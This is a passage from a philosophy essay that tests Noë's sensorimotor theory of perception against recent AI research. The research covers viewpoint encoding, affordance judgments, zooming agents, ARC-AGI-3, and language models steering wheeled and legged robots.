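Other systems fill in the part of an object that something else hides. According to *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion* (2026), existing methods struggle when most of the object is out of sight, and they do significantly better when guided by a language model's information about what such objects look like. This guidance makes the system less like a human perceiver in one respect. The half kiwi looks whole whatever the viewer knows about it, whereas the system improves by using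 information about kiwis. Noë would say this resembles thinking that there is money in the purse.

### Knowing how things look from elsewhere

Akola and Fouhey also built Z3D, a system that comes close to Husserl's if-then link. Given one or more photographs and the position of an imaginary camera, it produces a map of the distances that camera would measure, including distances to surfaces that the photographs don't show. It can do this for any position, so it computes something very like the function *a*(*k*), with depth in place of the full appearance and the camera's position in place of the body's. Where the photographs don't determine a distance, it generates a plausible one. It learned from overlapping views of the same places, indoors and outdoors, real and simulated.

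Z3D was trained with camera positions, but most image models are not. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) tested whether eight models trained without them still keep track of viewpoint. They included image generators, models trained on pictures alone and models trained to match pictures with text. Ding rendered scenes with a red ball and a blue ball on a chequered floor and moved the camera round them, adjusting it each time so that the centres of the balls stayed on the same two pixels. Because the balls' positions in the picture never changed, only perspective, shading and shadows showed where the camera was.

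Ding then fitted a linear readout of the camera's direction to each model's internal activity. For camera positions like those used in the fitting, typical errors were 2 to 7 degrees. That proves little, because a small network given only measurements of the balls and their shadows did equally well. For positions well outside that range, the small network was off by 63 degrees on average, where guessing would give 90, while seven of the eight models were off by only 6 to 8 degrees and the eighth by 22. The models must therefore encode direction in a more general form than a handful of measurements.

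The result is much weaker with realistic objects. When Ding replaced the balls with scanned household objects, each pair had its own code for direction, and no single code worked for all pairs. Some readouts did worse than chance at unfamiliar camera positions.

Ding also changed the code inside one of the image generators, PixArt-α, to see what it was for. When Ding erased the code, the error in reading direction from the next stage of the network rose from 7 degrees to 37, while erasing a similar amount of other information made hardly any difference. So later stages get their information about direction largely through this code. But when Ding rewrote the code to specify a view from 90 or 180 degrees further round, the picture turned by at most 7 degrees, and the balls' material and shadows changed instead. PixArt-α has information about where the camera is. To come near the fourth condition,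 it would also have to be able to use that information to work out how things would look from somewhere else, and this experiment gives no sign that it can.

The best candidates for that ability are VGGT and Z3D, which both learned from views with known camera positions. Bonnen and colleagues compare those positions to the signals people get from two eyes, touch and their sense of their own body's position. The comparison is fair if we consider only the information provided, but a person's signals are about where she herself has gone, while the models' labels record where somebody's camera was. VGGT learned about cameras in general, and that was enough to match people on a demanding test of shape.

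### What a scene lets you do

Models trained on pictures and text do worse when the question is about the viewer's body. In *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026) asked 2,043 people and 18 vision-language models to describe 40 photographs that had never been public. Some of the 15 tasks were factual, such as listing the objects in the scene, while others concerned sounds and smells, feelings, or what would happen next. Three were about affordances, the actions a scene allows: listing what one could do there, telling a blind person how to walk through, and saying where one might sit down.

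Most of these tasks have no correct answer, so Rosenberg and colleagues measured how far a model's descriptions were from people's. On their scale, 0 means as close as people's descriptions are to one another, and 1 means as far off as a description of a different photograph. The models' answers about affordances were about 0.18 further from people's than their answers to the other tasks. Better prompts brought the models closer to people on feelings, senses and the future, but not on affordances. Newer models, up to GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, weren't reliably better either, although the trend slightly favoured them.

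Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gap. Long prompts, excessive hedging and generic answers didn't explain it. To test whether poor vision did, they gave six of the models written descriptions full of distances and directions instead of the photographs. The models' average distance from people on walking and sitting rose from 0.16 to 0.22. Another 800 people given the same descriptions were at 0.11, so the text contained enough information. Telling the models "You are standing where the camera is" helped, mainly with sitting. They also compared photo captions with how-to guides and found that captions almost never address a "you" who might do something.

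Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that understanding what a scene allows may take three-dimensional experience as an agent. But their own finding about captions suggests that the problem may be that people rarely write down what is obvious to anyone with a body. If that is the problem, more text describing such things might fix it. The scale also measures how closely a model's answers resemble what people say, not whether a chair would hold someone. A model that sensibly mentioned sitting on a low wall would score lower if no person had thought of it.

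The study is weaker evidence for Noë than it looks. Noë separated perceiving from guiding action to account for patients who see a cup but can't reach for it. Finding somewhere to sit belongs with guiding action, so the same distinction makes it hard for him to count the models' trouble with chairs as evidence for his view.

### Using the picture in thought

Vision-language models have a strong claim to meeting the eighth condition, since they can use what is in a photograph to answer questions, compare options or draw up a plan. But GPT-5's performance on the illusions shows that what enters the reasoning may not have come from the picture. Gao and colleagues think the problem lies in the design, because the encoder processes the picture once, before reasoning starts, and the model can't return to the picture for details the encoder left out.

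If two pictures give a language model exactly the same input, it will compute the same answer for both. When the pictures need different answers, the model must therefore get at least one wrong, however long it reasons. Gao and colleagues suspect that encoders trained to match pictures with text keep details that are easy to put into words, such as a cat being on a table, but lose harder ones, such as whether two lines cross. Giving models three worked examples in the prompt hardly raised their scores on the Turing Eye Test.

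But their own training experiment counts against blaming the *order* of events. The retrained Qwen model still encoded each picture once and reasoned afterwards, and it got about nine in ten right. What had changed was what the encoder kept. Gao and colleagues reply that the improvement didn't carry over to tasks in other visual styles, which is a fair complaint about what the encoder had learned. It doesn't show that seeing first and thinking later can't work. People who glimpse a photograph for a few hundredths of a second have to think about it afterwards too. (Models that zoom in while they reason can go back for more, but they also begin to control their input.)

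The more important gap seems to be that the relevant abilities belong to separate models. VGGT more plausibly knows how a shape looks from elsewhere but doesn't plan or talk, while GPT-5 does both but couldn't tell when somebody had changed the circles. Engineers could combine these abilities, but good results from two separate models don't show that there is a single system that perceives.

### Scores and what perceiving is

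Suppose a new model combines them and passes every test above. Prinz and Noë could both accept its scores and still disagree about whether it perceives. Prinz could say that it perceives without any knowledge of its own movement, and that Noë is therefore wrong. Noë could say that it does not perceive and is only extremely good at answering questions about photographs.

Low scores also don't settle whether image models can perceive. When a model does badly at finding somewhere to sit, its lack of a body is only one possible cause, because it also lacks a childhood, other senses and much else. People fail visual tests too, and we usually conclude that they saw wrongly or poorly, not that they can't perceive.

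Scores can still refute claims about learning. VGGT is a counterexample to the claim that recognising shapes from new angles can only be learned by first moving around. Noë sometimes seems to rely on this claim, for instance when he explains the clumsy kittens. Scores can also show that a system gave the right answers for the wrong reason. GPT-5 did very well on illusions in their original form but worse on altered versions.

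A score based on a still image can't distinguish a system that could be perceiving, on Noë's account, from one that couldn't. Suppose engineers make two copies of a trained model. One answers questions about photographs that strangers send in. The other runs in a robot, where its outputs turn the camera and so determine which images it receives next. If both copies are given the same picture of a cup, they do the same computation and produce the same answer, so any score based on that picture will be the same for both. Yet on Noë's account only the copy in the robot could be perceiving the cup.

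## Whether control over one's input is enough

The copy of the model that runs in a robot can bring the hidden handle into view by moving the camera around the cup. But even a simple program can control its input. A program that requests the next photograph in a folder determines what it receives next, and nobody would say that it is looking around. Whether control helps a system to perceive depends on what its outputs change and how regularly its input changes in response.

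### Zooming in on a picture

Many current models can crop an image while they reason and receive the enlarged piece as new input. *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) describes one such system, ActiveForager, which answers questions about video as it plays. In a swimming clip, zooming in made the timer readable. Models often work from a shrunken copy of each frame, so the original can contain detail they haven't yet received.

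Movement here means moving and resizing a window. If the window's left edge is at *c* and the magnification is *m*, a point at *u* in the original appears at *m*(*u* − *c*) in the enlarged piece. When the window moves ten pixels to the right, everything in it moves left by 10*m* pixels, whether it belongs to the cup or to the wall behind it.

A model can't tell the two tiles apart by zooming. Zooming in by a factor of two enlarges the images of both tiles from 0.1*f* to 0.2*f*, whereas walking half a metre towards them enlarges the near tile's image to 0.2*f* but the far tile's only to about 0.13*f*. Nor can any window on the photograph show the back of the cup. A zooming model has something like O'Regan and Noë's rules of the eye, since turning an eye also shifts near and far things together, but nothing like their rules of the object. It can explore only the picture of the cup, as a person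 with a magnifying glass would.

Models also gain less from looking closer than one might expect. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) introduces ActiveVision, a test of 17 tasks with five items each. Typical tasks include following a path through a maze, counting the closed regions in a tangle and finding a panel that differs slightly from its partner. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per item. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. When the models had to trace a route, they usually went wrong within the first two steps. More reasoning hardly helped. GPT-5.5 at its lowest setting scored 2.4%, the same as without the image, and raising the cost per item nearly a hundredfold added only eight points.

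The models received one still image and had no way to get another view of it, while the people could move their eyes. These scores therefore can't show that models look around badly, despite the test's name. In a more informative second set of runs, the researchers turned three of the models into coding agents that could crop the image, measure it and inspect the results. Fable 5's score rose to 50.6% and GPT-5.5's to 37.6%.

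The agents got the ability to look again and the ability to compute at the same time, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Much of the agents' success probably came from computing, since they did best on tasks that a measurement could settle. Tracing remained difficult. Fable 5 got 10 of 25 items right, and GPT-5.5 got one. In one maze, an agent's code misclassified a shadowed hedge as a corridor and drew a route through it, which the agent accepted after looking at the drawing.

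Newer models do much better on some tasks of this kind. According to the Chinese news site IT之家's *让 AI 学会“挑刺”*, the research group Epoch AI gave models 60 photographs of IKEA furniture, much of it deliberately misassembled, along with the manual, a zoom tool and a code interpreter. GPT-6 Astra was right 80% of the time, up from 28% for the leading model of November 2025. But a Russian report, iXBT's *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), describes a test with questions such as whether a car will fit through a gap. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% and people 93.1%, and cropping the images to imitate focusing made very little difference. A closer look helps a model that has missed a small detail, but it doesn't help much when the model can see the whole gap and can't tell how wide it is.

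### Acting in a simulated world

A simulated camera can go behind a simulated cup, so both kinds of rule are available. In *3DHarnessBench* (2026), models inspect a virtual object from viewpoints they choose and then write code to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro called its inspection tools eight times on average, compared with nearly 26 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini's reconstructions improved substantially when it received the views that Fable 5 had collected, though this test covered only ten objects.

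This reverses the result of Held and Hein's carousel, where the walking kittens did better. Gemini did better as a passenger because Fable 5 was a better driver and provided the good views that Gemini had lacked when it controlled the camera itself. The comparison measured performance on one task after training, so it can't show whether a system could *acquire* sight as a passenger. It does fit the earlier suspicion about the camera on a blind person's head, that control matters mainly for the information it brings.

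In some simulated worlds, the model also has to discover what its actions do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games with no instructions, so the player is in much the same position as the engineers whose control panel the sea monster had scrambled. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that every leading system scored below 1% when the test came out. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard software, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it reached 99.9% with software that also preserved its reasoning between requests.

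A general model can now quickly learn new relations between its actions and its input, but these need not be *sensorimotor* contingencies. If pressing a key slides a block across the board, the player has changed something in the game without changing where it is looking from. A chess player's moves also change what she sees next, but nobody thinks that she sees the board by understanding the rules of chess.

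*ENACT* (2025) tests something nearer to the fourth condition. A model receives views from the perspective of someone interacting with things. In the forward version, it also receives the actions and must put the resulting views in order. In the inverse version, it receives the changes in view and must put the actions in order. The models never act during the test, so it measures understanding without control.

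Models consistently did better on the inverse version, but the forward version is closer to what Noë and Husserl describe, since "if I move in this way, then these appearances will follow" predicts appearances from movement. The models were also biased towards actions with the right hand, and did considerably worse when the camera was unlike a human viewpoint. They seem to have learned how the world looks to people as they move, and most people are right-handed and have their eyes well above the floor. These are human sensorimotor contingencies, and a robot with a camera at ankle height would need to learn different ones.

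### Learning what a movement will do

A robot can learn its sensorimotor contingencies by trying to predict its own input. From its current sensor readings, *s*, and the command it is about to send to its motors, *m*, it computes a prediction, *F*(*s*, *m*), of its next sensor readings. Then it moves, compares the prediction with the actual readings, and adjusts *F* to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, *F* contains the contingencies in a usable form without anyone having programmed them in.

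The present input often isn't enough to predict the effect of a movement. The two tiles look the same, but a step to the side shifts the near one's image twice as far. A robot that predicts the shift from only the present picture and the command can't be right about both. If it meets the two tiles equally often, and training penalises the square of the error, its best prediction is halfway between the two shifts, which is wrong every time. A robot that remembers its previous step and the shift that followed can get the next one right. Like the perceiver who walked round the turning cup, it needs a record of what it has done.

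Alban Laflaquière, a robotics researcher who has worked with O'Regan, used prediction to study how an agent could discover space. In *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction* (2019), he and Michael Garcia Ortiz simulated an arm with three joints and a camera at its tip. A network received the camera's current reading and the joint positions before and after a movement, and learned to predict the next reading. Different combinations of joint positions can put the camera in the same place, but the network had no information about where the camera was.

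As the agent's predictions improved, its internal code came to group the postures that put the camera in the same place, and to arrange those places much as they are arranged in real space. This grouping helps with prediction because, whatever the room contains, all the postures in a group give the same view. The order did not appear when the room also moved at random during the arm's movements, so that the movements no longer predicted the views. In an earlier paper, Laflaquière and Nikolas Hemion treated objects in a similar way. Their agent identified an object as a network of links between movement and sensation that persisted in different surroundings.

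These experiments partly answer the critics who asked what a brain does if it can't reason like an engineer, by showing that it could simply reduce its errors. They also weaken Block's example of the laptop, because Laflaquière's network learned its contingencies from the effects of movement instead of having them programmed in. What it learned is closer to a skill than to a stock of facts, though the network only makes predictions and doesn't yet use them for anything.

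Some current robots use world-action models, which combine predicting what the cameras will show with choosing what to do. *ActiveWAM* (2026) adds control over where the robot looks. In successful runs on one set of tasks, the robot's gaze moved about three-quarters of a second before the corresponding action, much as people's eyes tend to reach a cup before their hands do. When the positions of cameras and grippers differed from those in training, ActiveWAM beat the strongest competing system by 11 to 13 percentage points. Moving a robot's camera is a mild version of putting goggles on a person, because familiar commands now have unfamiliar visual effects. The result suggests that ActiveWAM's skill survives such a change better than that of competing systems, but it isn't evidence that ActiveWAM readjusts as a person wearing goggles does.

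### General models in robot bodies

In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli and Martins (2026) connected GPT-5.1, which had learned from text and images without a body, to a small two-wheeled robot with a front camera and no sense of touch. After each picture, the model could make the robot move forward or backward for a chosen number of seconds, or turn by a chosen number of degrees. The model kept all the earlier pictures and its own written reasoning. Its first mission was to find a toy penguin and touch it, and it succeeded in four of five trials. In the fifth, the robot got stuck against a table leg. The second mission was to knock the penguin over, and it succeeded in two of five trials. In another trial, the robot reached the penguin but didn't topple it, and in the other two the model never found the penguin.

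In one run, the penguin was slightly left of centre, and GPT-5.1 ordered the robot to advance 60 cm. The penguin vanished from the picture. GPT-5.1 wrote that the penguin was now probably off to the left and correctly turned the robot 25 degrees that way. The geometry is the same as for the tiles. A toy 15 cm to the left and 80 cm ahead is about 11 degrees off centre, and after the robot advances 60 cm, the toy is about 37 degrees off.

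Spinelli and Martins take this as a sign that the model grasps the consequences of its own movements. It is, but GPT-5.1 worked out those consequences only after moving. Before the advance, it had written that the penguin would stay roughly in front. Later in the same run, it ordered another advance, predicting that the penguin would look larger, and the penguin disappeared again. Both times it explained afterwards what it had failed to predict. *ENACT* found the same pattern in models that weren't moving. GPT-5.1 then mistook a different penguin in the background for the one it had lost.

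Ten trials with one model can't establish much about reliability. They are better evidence about learning, because GPT-5.1 steered well enough to find things even though, according to Spinelli and Martins, it had no training with a body or in simulation. However, its commands had names such as "turn left" and did what the names suggest, which was help the scrambled engineers lacked. A harder test would secretly change what a command does.

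*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) included two tests of whether a model can notice and correct errors in its movement, among eleven navigation tasks for a four-legged robot. In one, the software silently corrupted the model's commands, so the robot drifted and the model had to compensate. In the other, a turn stopped short, and the model had to see this from the next picture and finish the turn. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 on correcting turns. The turning test is close to the one Noë needs for patients with optic ataxia, which would check whether they notice when the view changes by the wrong amount. Over all eleven tasks, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100, and models still failed when they needed a stable memory of the space or of where they were in it.

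The models in that experiment sent a direction and a speed to a separate, pretrained controller, which moved the robot's legs. When models controlled a robot arm directly, they completed at most 5.5% of kitchen tasks. Controlling legs directly in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and the models could produce fewer than one, so Berman and colleagues paused the simulation between commands. This apparent lack of bodily skill may not matter much for perceiving. A rider doesn't know how to move a horse's legs, but she still understands how her view changes as the horse moves. To see, she needs to grasp where her eyes will go.

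The table applies the conditions about movement to the three kinds of system.

| Condition | Zooming model | Agent with a simulated body or camera | General model in a robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4. Understanding how its own movement would change appearances | For the window, but not for a viewpoint around the object | Partly, if *ENACT* is a guide | Partly, and better after the event than before |
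| 5. Having been moved | Only if moving the window counts | In the simulation | Yes, after its first command |
| 6. Having moved itself | Only if moving the window counts | In the simulation | Yes, if carrying out its commands counts |
| 7. Exploring now | Yes, within the picture | Yes | Yes, in separate steps |

GPT-5.1's training didn't change while it drove the robot, so its only experience of moving was the record of the current run. It had no such experience when it received the first picture. If a perceiver must have moved itself, GPT-5.1 couldn't have perceived anything at that point. But when the penguin was in view from the beginning, the model reliably identified it before the robot had moved. Anyone who accepts the sixth condition has to say that this first identification fell short of perceiving, but that later ones, made by the same network in the same way, might count as perceiving.

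### How much like ours the body must be

In *Sensorimotor chauvinism?*, a commentary on O'Regan and Noë's article, Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio worried that the theory would make every difference in sensorimotor contingencies matter to conscious visual experience. A creature whose eyes moved slightly differently from yours could then never see red exactly as you do, however similar its brain. They saw no good reason to make experience depend on such fine details.

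The theory doesn't exclude robots merely for having unfamiliar bodies, so a similar charge about perceiving would fail. The robot that chased the penguin has wheels and a wide-angle camera near the floor, so many of its sensorimotor contingencies are unlike anyone's. But a cup's handle disappears at one edge and comes back at the other for any camera that circles it. A robot could therefore perceive a cup by mastering the same rules about the cup that we do, even though the rules that depend on its camera differ from those that depend on our eyes.

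Clark and Toribio's ping-pong robot raises the opposite problem, that the theory is too permissive. O'Regan and Noë replied that the robot was too simple to have visual experience. It is less obvious that it doesn't *perceive* the ball. If it represents the ball's location across changes in lighting and angle, and sometimes gets the location wrong, it comes close to meeting Burge's criteria, and it also has a practical grasp of how its movements affect its input.

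Jan Degenaar, a philosopher who has written about the sensorimotor theory with O'Regan, proposes that a perceiver must be able to use its senses across many situations, which the ping-pong robot can't do. A person who sees the ball can also see that it has rolled under the radiator, or that somebody has left a cup on the table. The robot's cameras register all this, but the robot can't use the information. General models have nearly the opposite problem. GPT-5.1 could recognise a penguin, a table leg and a red cabinet but could hardly drive straight at any of them.

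It makes sense to require breadth if perceiving is a general ability rather than a trick for one task. But this requirement doesn't sharply separate systems that perceive from those that don't. Simple animals use their senses in fairly few situations, and Burge thinks some of them perceive. A system could also meet the requirement without a body, since one that only ever received photographs could use them in an enormous variety of situations.

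Chalmers thinks that a simulated body would be enough. In *Reality+* (2022), he argues that virtual worlds are real and that the objects in them are real digital objects. If so, an agent that walks round a virtual cup is perceiving a virtual cup, whose back it can go and look at, rather than hallucinating a cup. Even if Chalmers is wrong about virtual objects, an agent in a simulation could acquire the sensorimotor skill that Noë thinks perception requires. Suppose engineers train a network in a simulated house and then install it in a robot, which avoids real tables from the first minute. On Noë's account the robot has this skill, and the network must have acquired it in the simulation. Someone could still deny that the agent perceived virtual tables because there was nothing real to perceive, but they couldn't deny that it had the skill.

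Rafiee and Sutton are less satisfied with simulation because it leaves out much of the variability of real bodies and surroundings. This is a good practical objection to robots that fail outside the laboratory, but it doesn't count against virtual bodies in principle, since a simulation could be richer than the lives of many animals.

### Whether the body must be alive

Some defenders of the enactive approach, the family of views that includes Noë's, think a perceiver must not only move but also be *autopoietic*, meaning that it continually produces and maintains itself, as living things do. As Rafiee and Sutton explain this view, what such a creature does can go well or badly for it because it may fail to maintain itself, and it perceives its surroundings in terms of what helps or threatens it.

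Rafiee and Sutton distinguish a machine's ability to evaluate its own behaviour from a standard of success that comes from the machine itself. A system that learns from labelled photographs has neither. A reinforcement learning system does evaluate what it has done, including the later effects of its actions, but its designers usually choose the reward that defines success. Some researchers have let systems reward themselves for learning something or for gaining control over their surroundings, but Rafiee and Sutton think even these systems fall short of full autonomy.

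The best reason to take the requirement seriously is Hutto's objection that the broken missile fails only by its engineers' standard. If a system had to keep itself in existence, its mastery could fail by a standard of its own. Needs might also help with Husserl's puzzle about which similarities count, since a thirsty animal has a reason to group a cup with other things that hold water.

Having something at stake seems to explain why a creature cares about what it perceives, but a perception can be accurate or inaccurate whether or not the creature cares. If you see a square rim as round, you are wrong about it even if nothing in your life depends on it. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery runs low maintains itself to a small extent, but it would be strange if adding the charger turned its registering of the stairs into perceiving them. A defender can answer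 that recharging is far too little and that a real perceiver must also build and repair its own parts. That answer is consistent, but it makes the link with perceiving even harder to see, because growing new cells has no obvious bearing on whether a rim looks round.

Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether self-maintenance in a machine would mean looking after its battery, its hardware or its learned abilities. Degenaar and O'Regan, in *Sensorimotor Theory and Enactivism* (2017), reject the requirement. They distinguish sensorimotor enactivism, which explains perceptual consciousness by perceptual capacities themselves, from autopoietic enactivism, which ties it to life, and they use artificial consciousness to illustrate the difference. The case for needing a living body is arguably strongest for consciousness, which is their subject, so if it fails there, it is unlikely to succeed for perceiving.

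### What Noë says about computers

Noë has become more outspoken about AI, though mostly about thinking and knowing. Rafiee and Sutton describe a 2024 reply by Noë, Mariel Goddu and Evan Thompson, whose title includes the claim that large language models "don't know anything". In the reply's example, a system that has learned the order of traffic lights can predict that red follows yellow, but it has only tracked a regularity and doesn't understand how anyone could change the sequence.

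This fairly describes a model that only watches traffic, but it applies much less well to a system that can press the button at the crossing, see what happens and try something else when the light doesn't change. GPT-6 Astra experimented in this way in games it had never seen. The argument therefore suggests that control over input matters, but it does not count against systems that have that control.

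In *Rage Against the Machine*, an essay in the magazine *Aeon* from the same year, Noë argues that computers can't think, because thinking involves resistance. People follow the rules of a language or a game, but they also struggle with them, argue about them and change them, and he thinks no machine does this. Even if he is right, this doesn't show that computers can't perceive. Noë has said that perceivers have to think, but he doesn't deny that cats see, and cats don't argue about rules. The thought that seeing requires must therefore be much more modest than the thought he denies to computers, and he would need a separate argument that computers lack it.

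Noë makes another, more threatening claim in the essay, that computers don't really *do* anything and that people do things with them, such as playing chess or adding up. If this extends to robots, then GPT-5.1 never moved itself towards the penguin, because Spinelli and Martins moved it there using a very elaborate tool. It would therefore fail the sixth condition however far it travelled.

If the robot doesn't act, it would be in the position of Overgaard's carried creatures, which Overgaard thinks could still perceive things in space. So Noë can't exclude the robot just by denying that it acts. He would also have to show that Overgaard is wrong about these creatures, and his best evidence for that is an experiment in which kittens were carried on a carousel.
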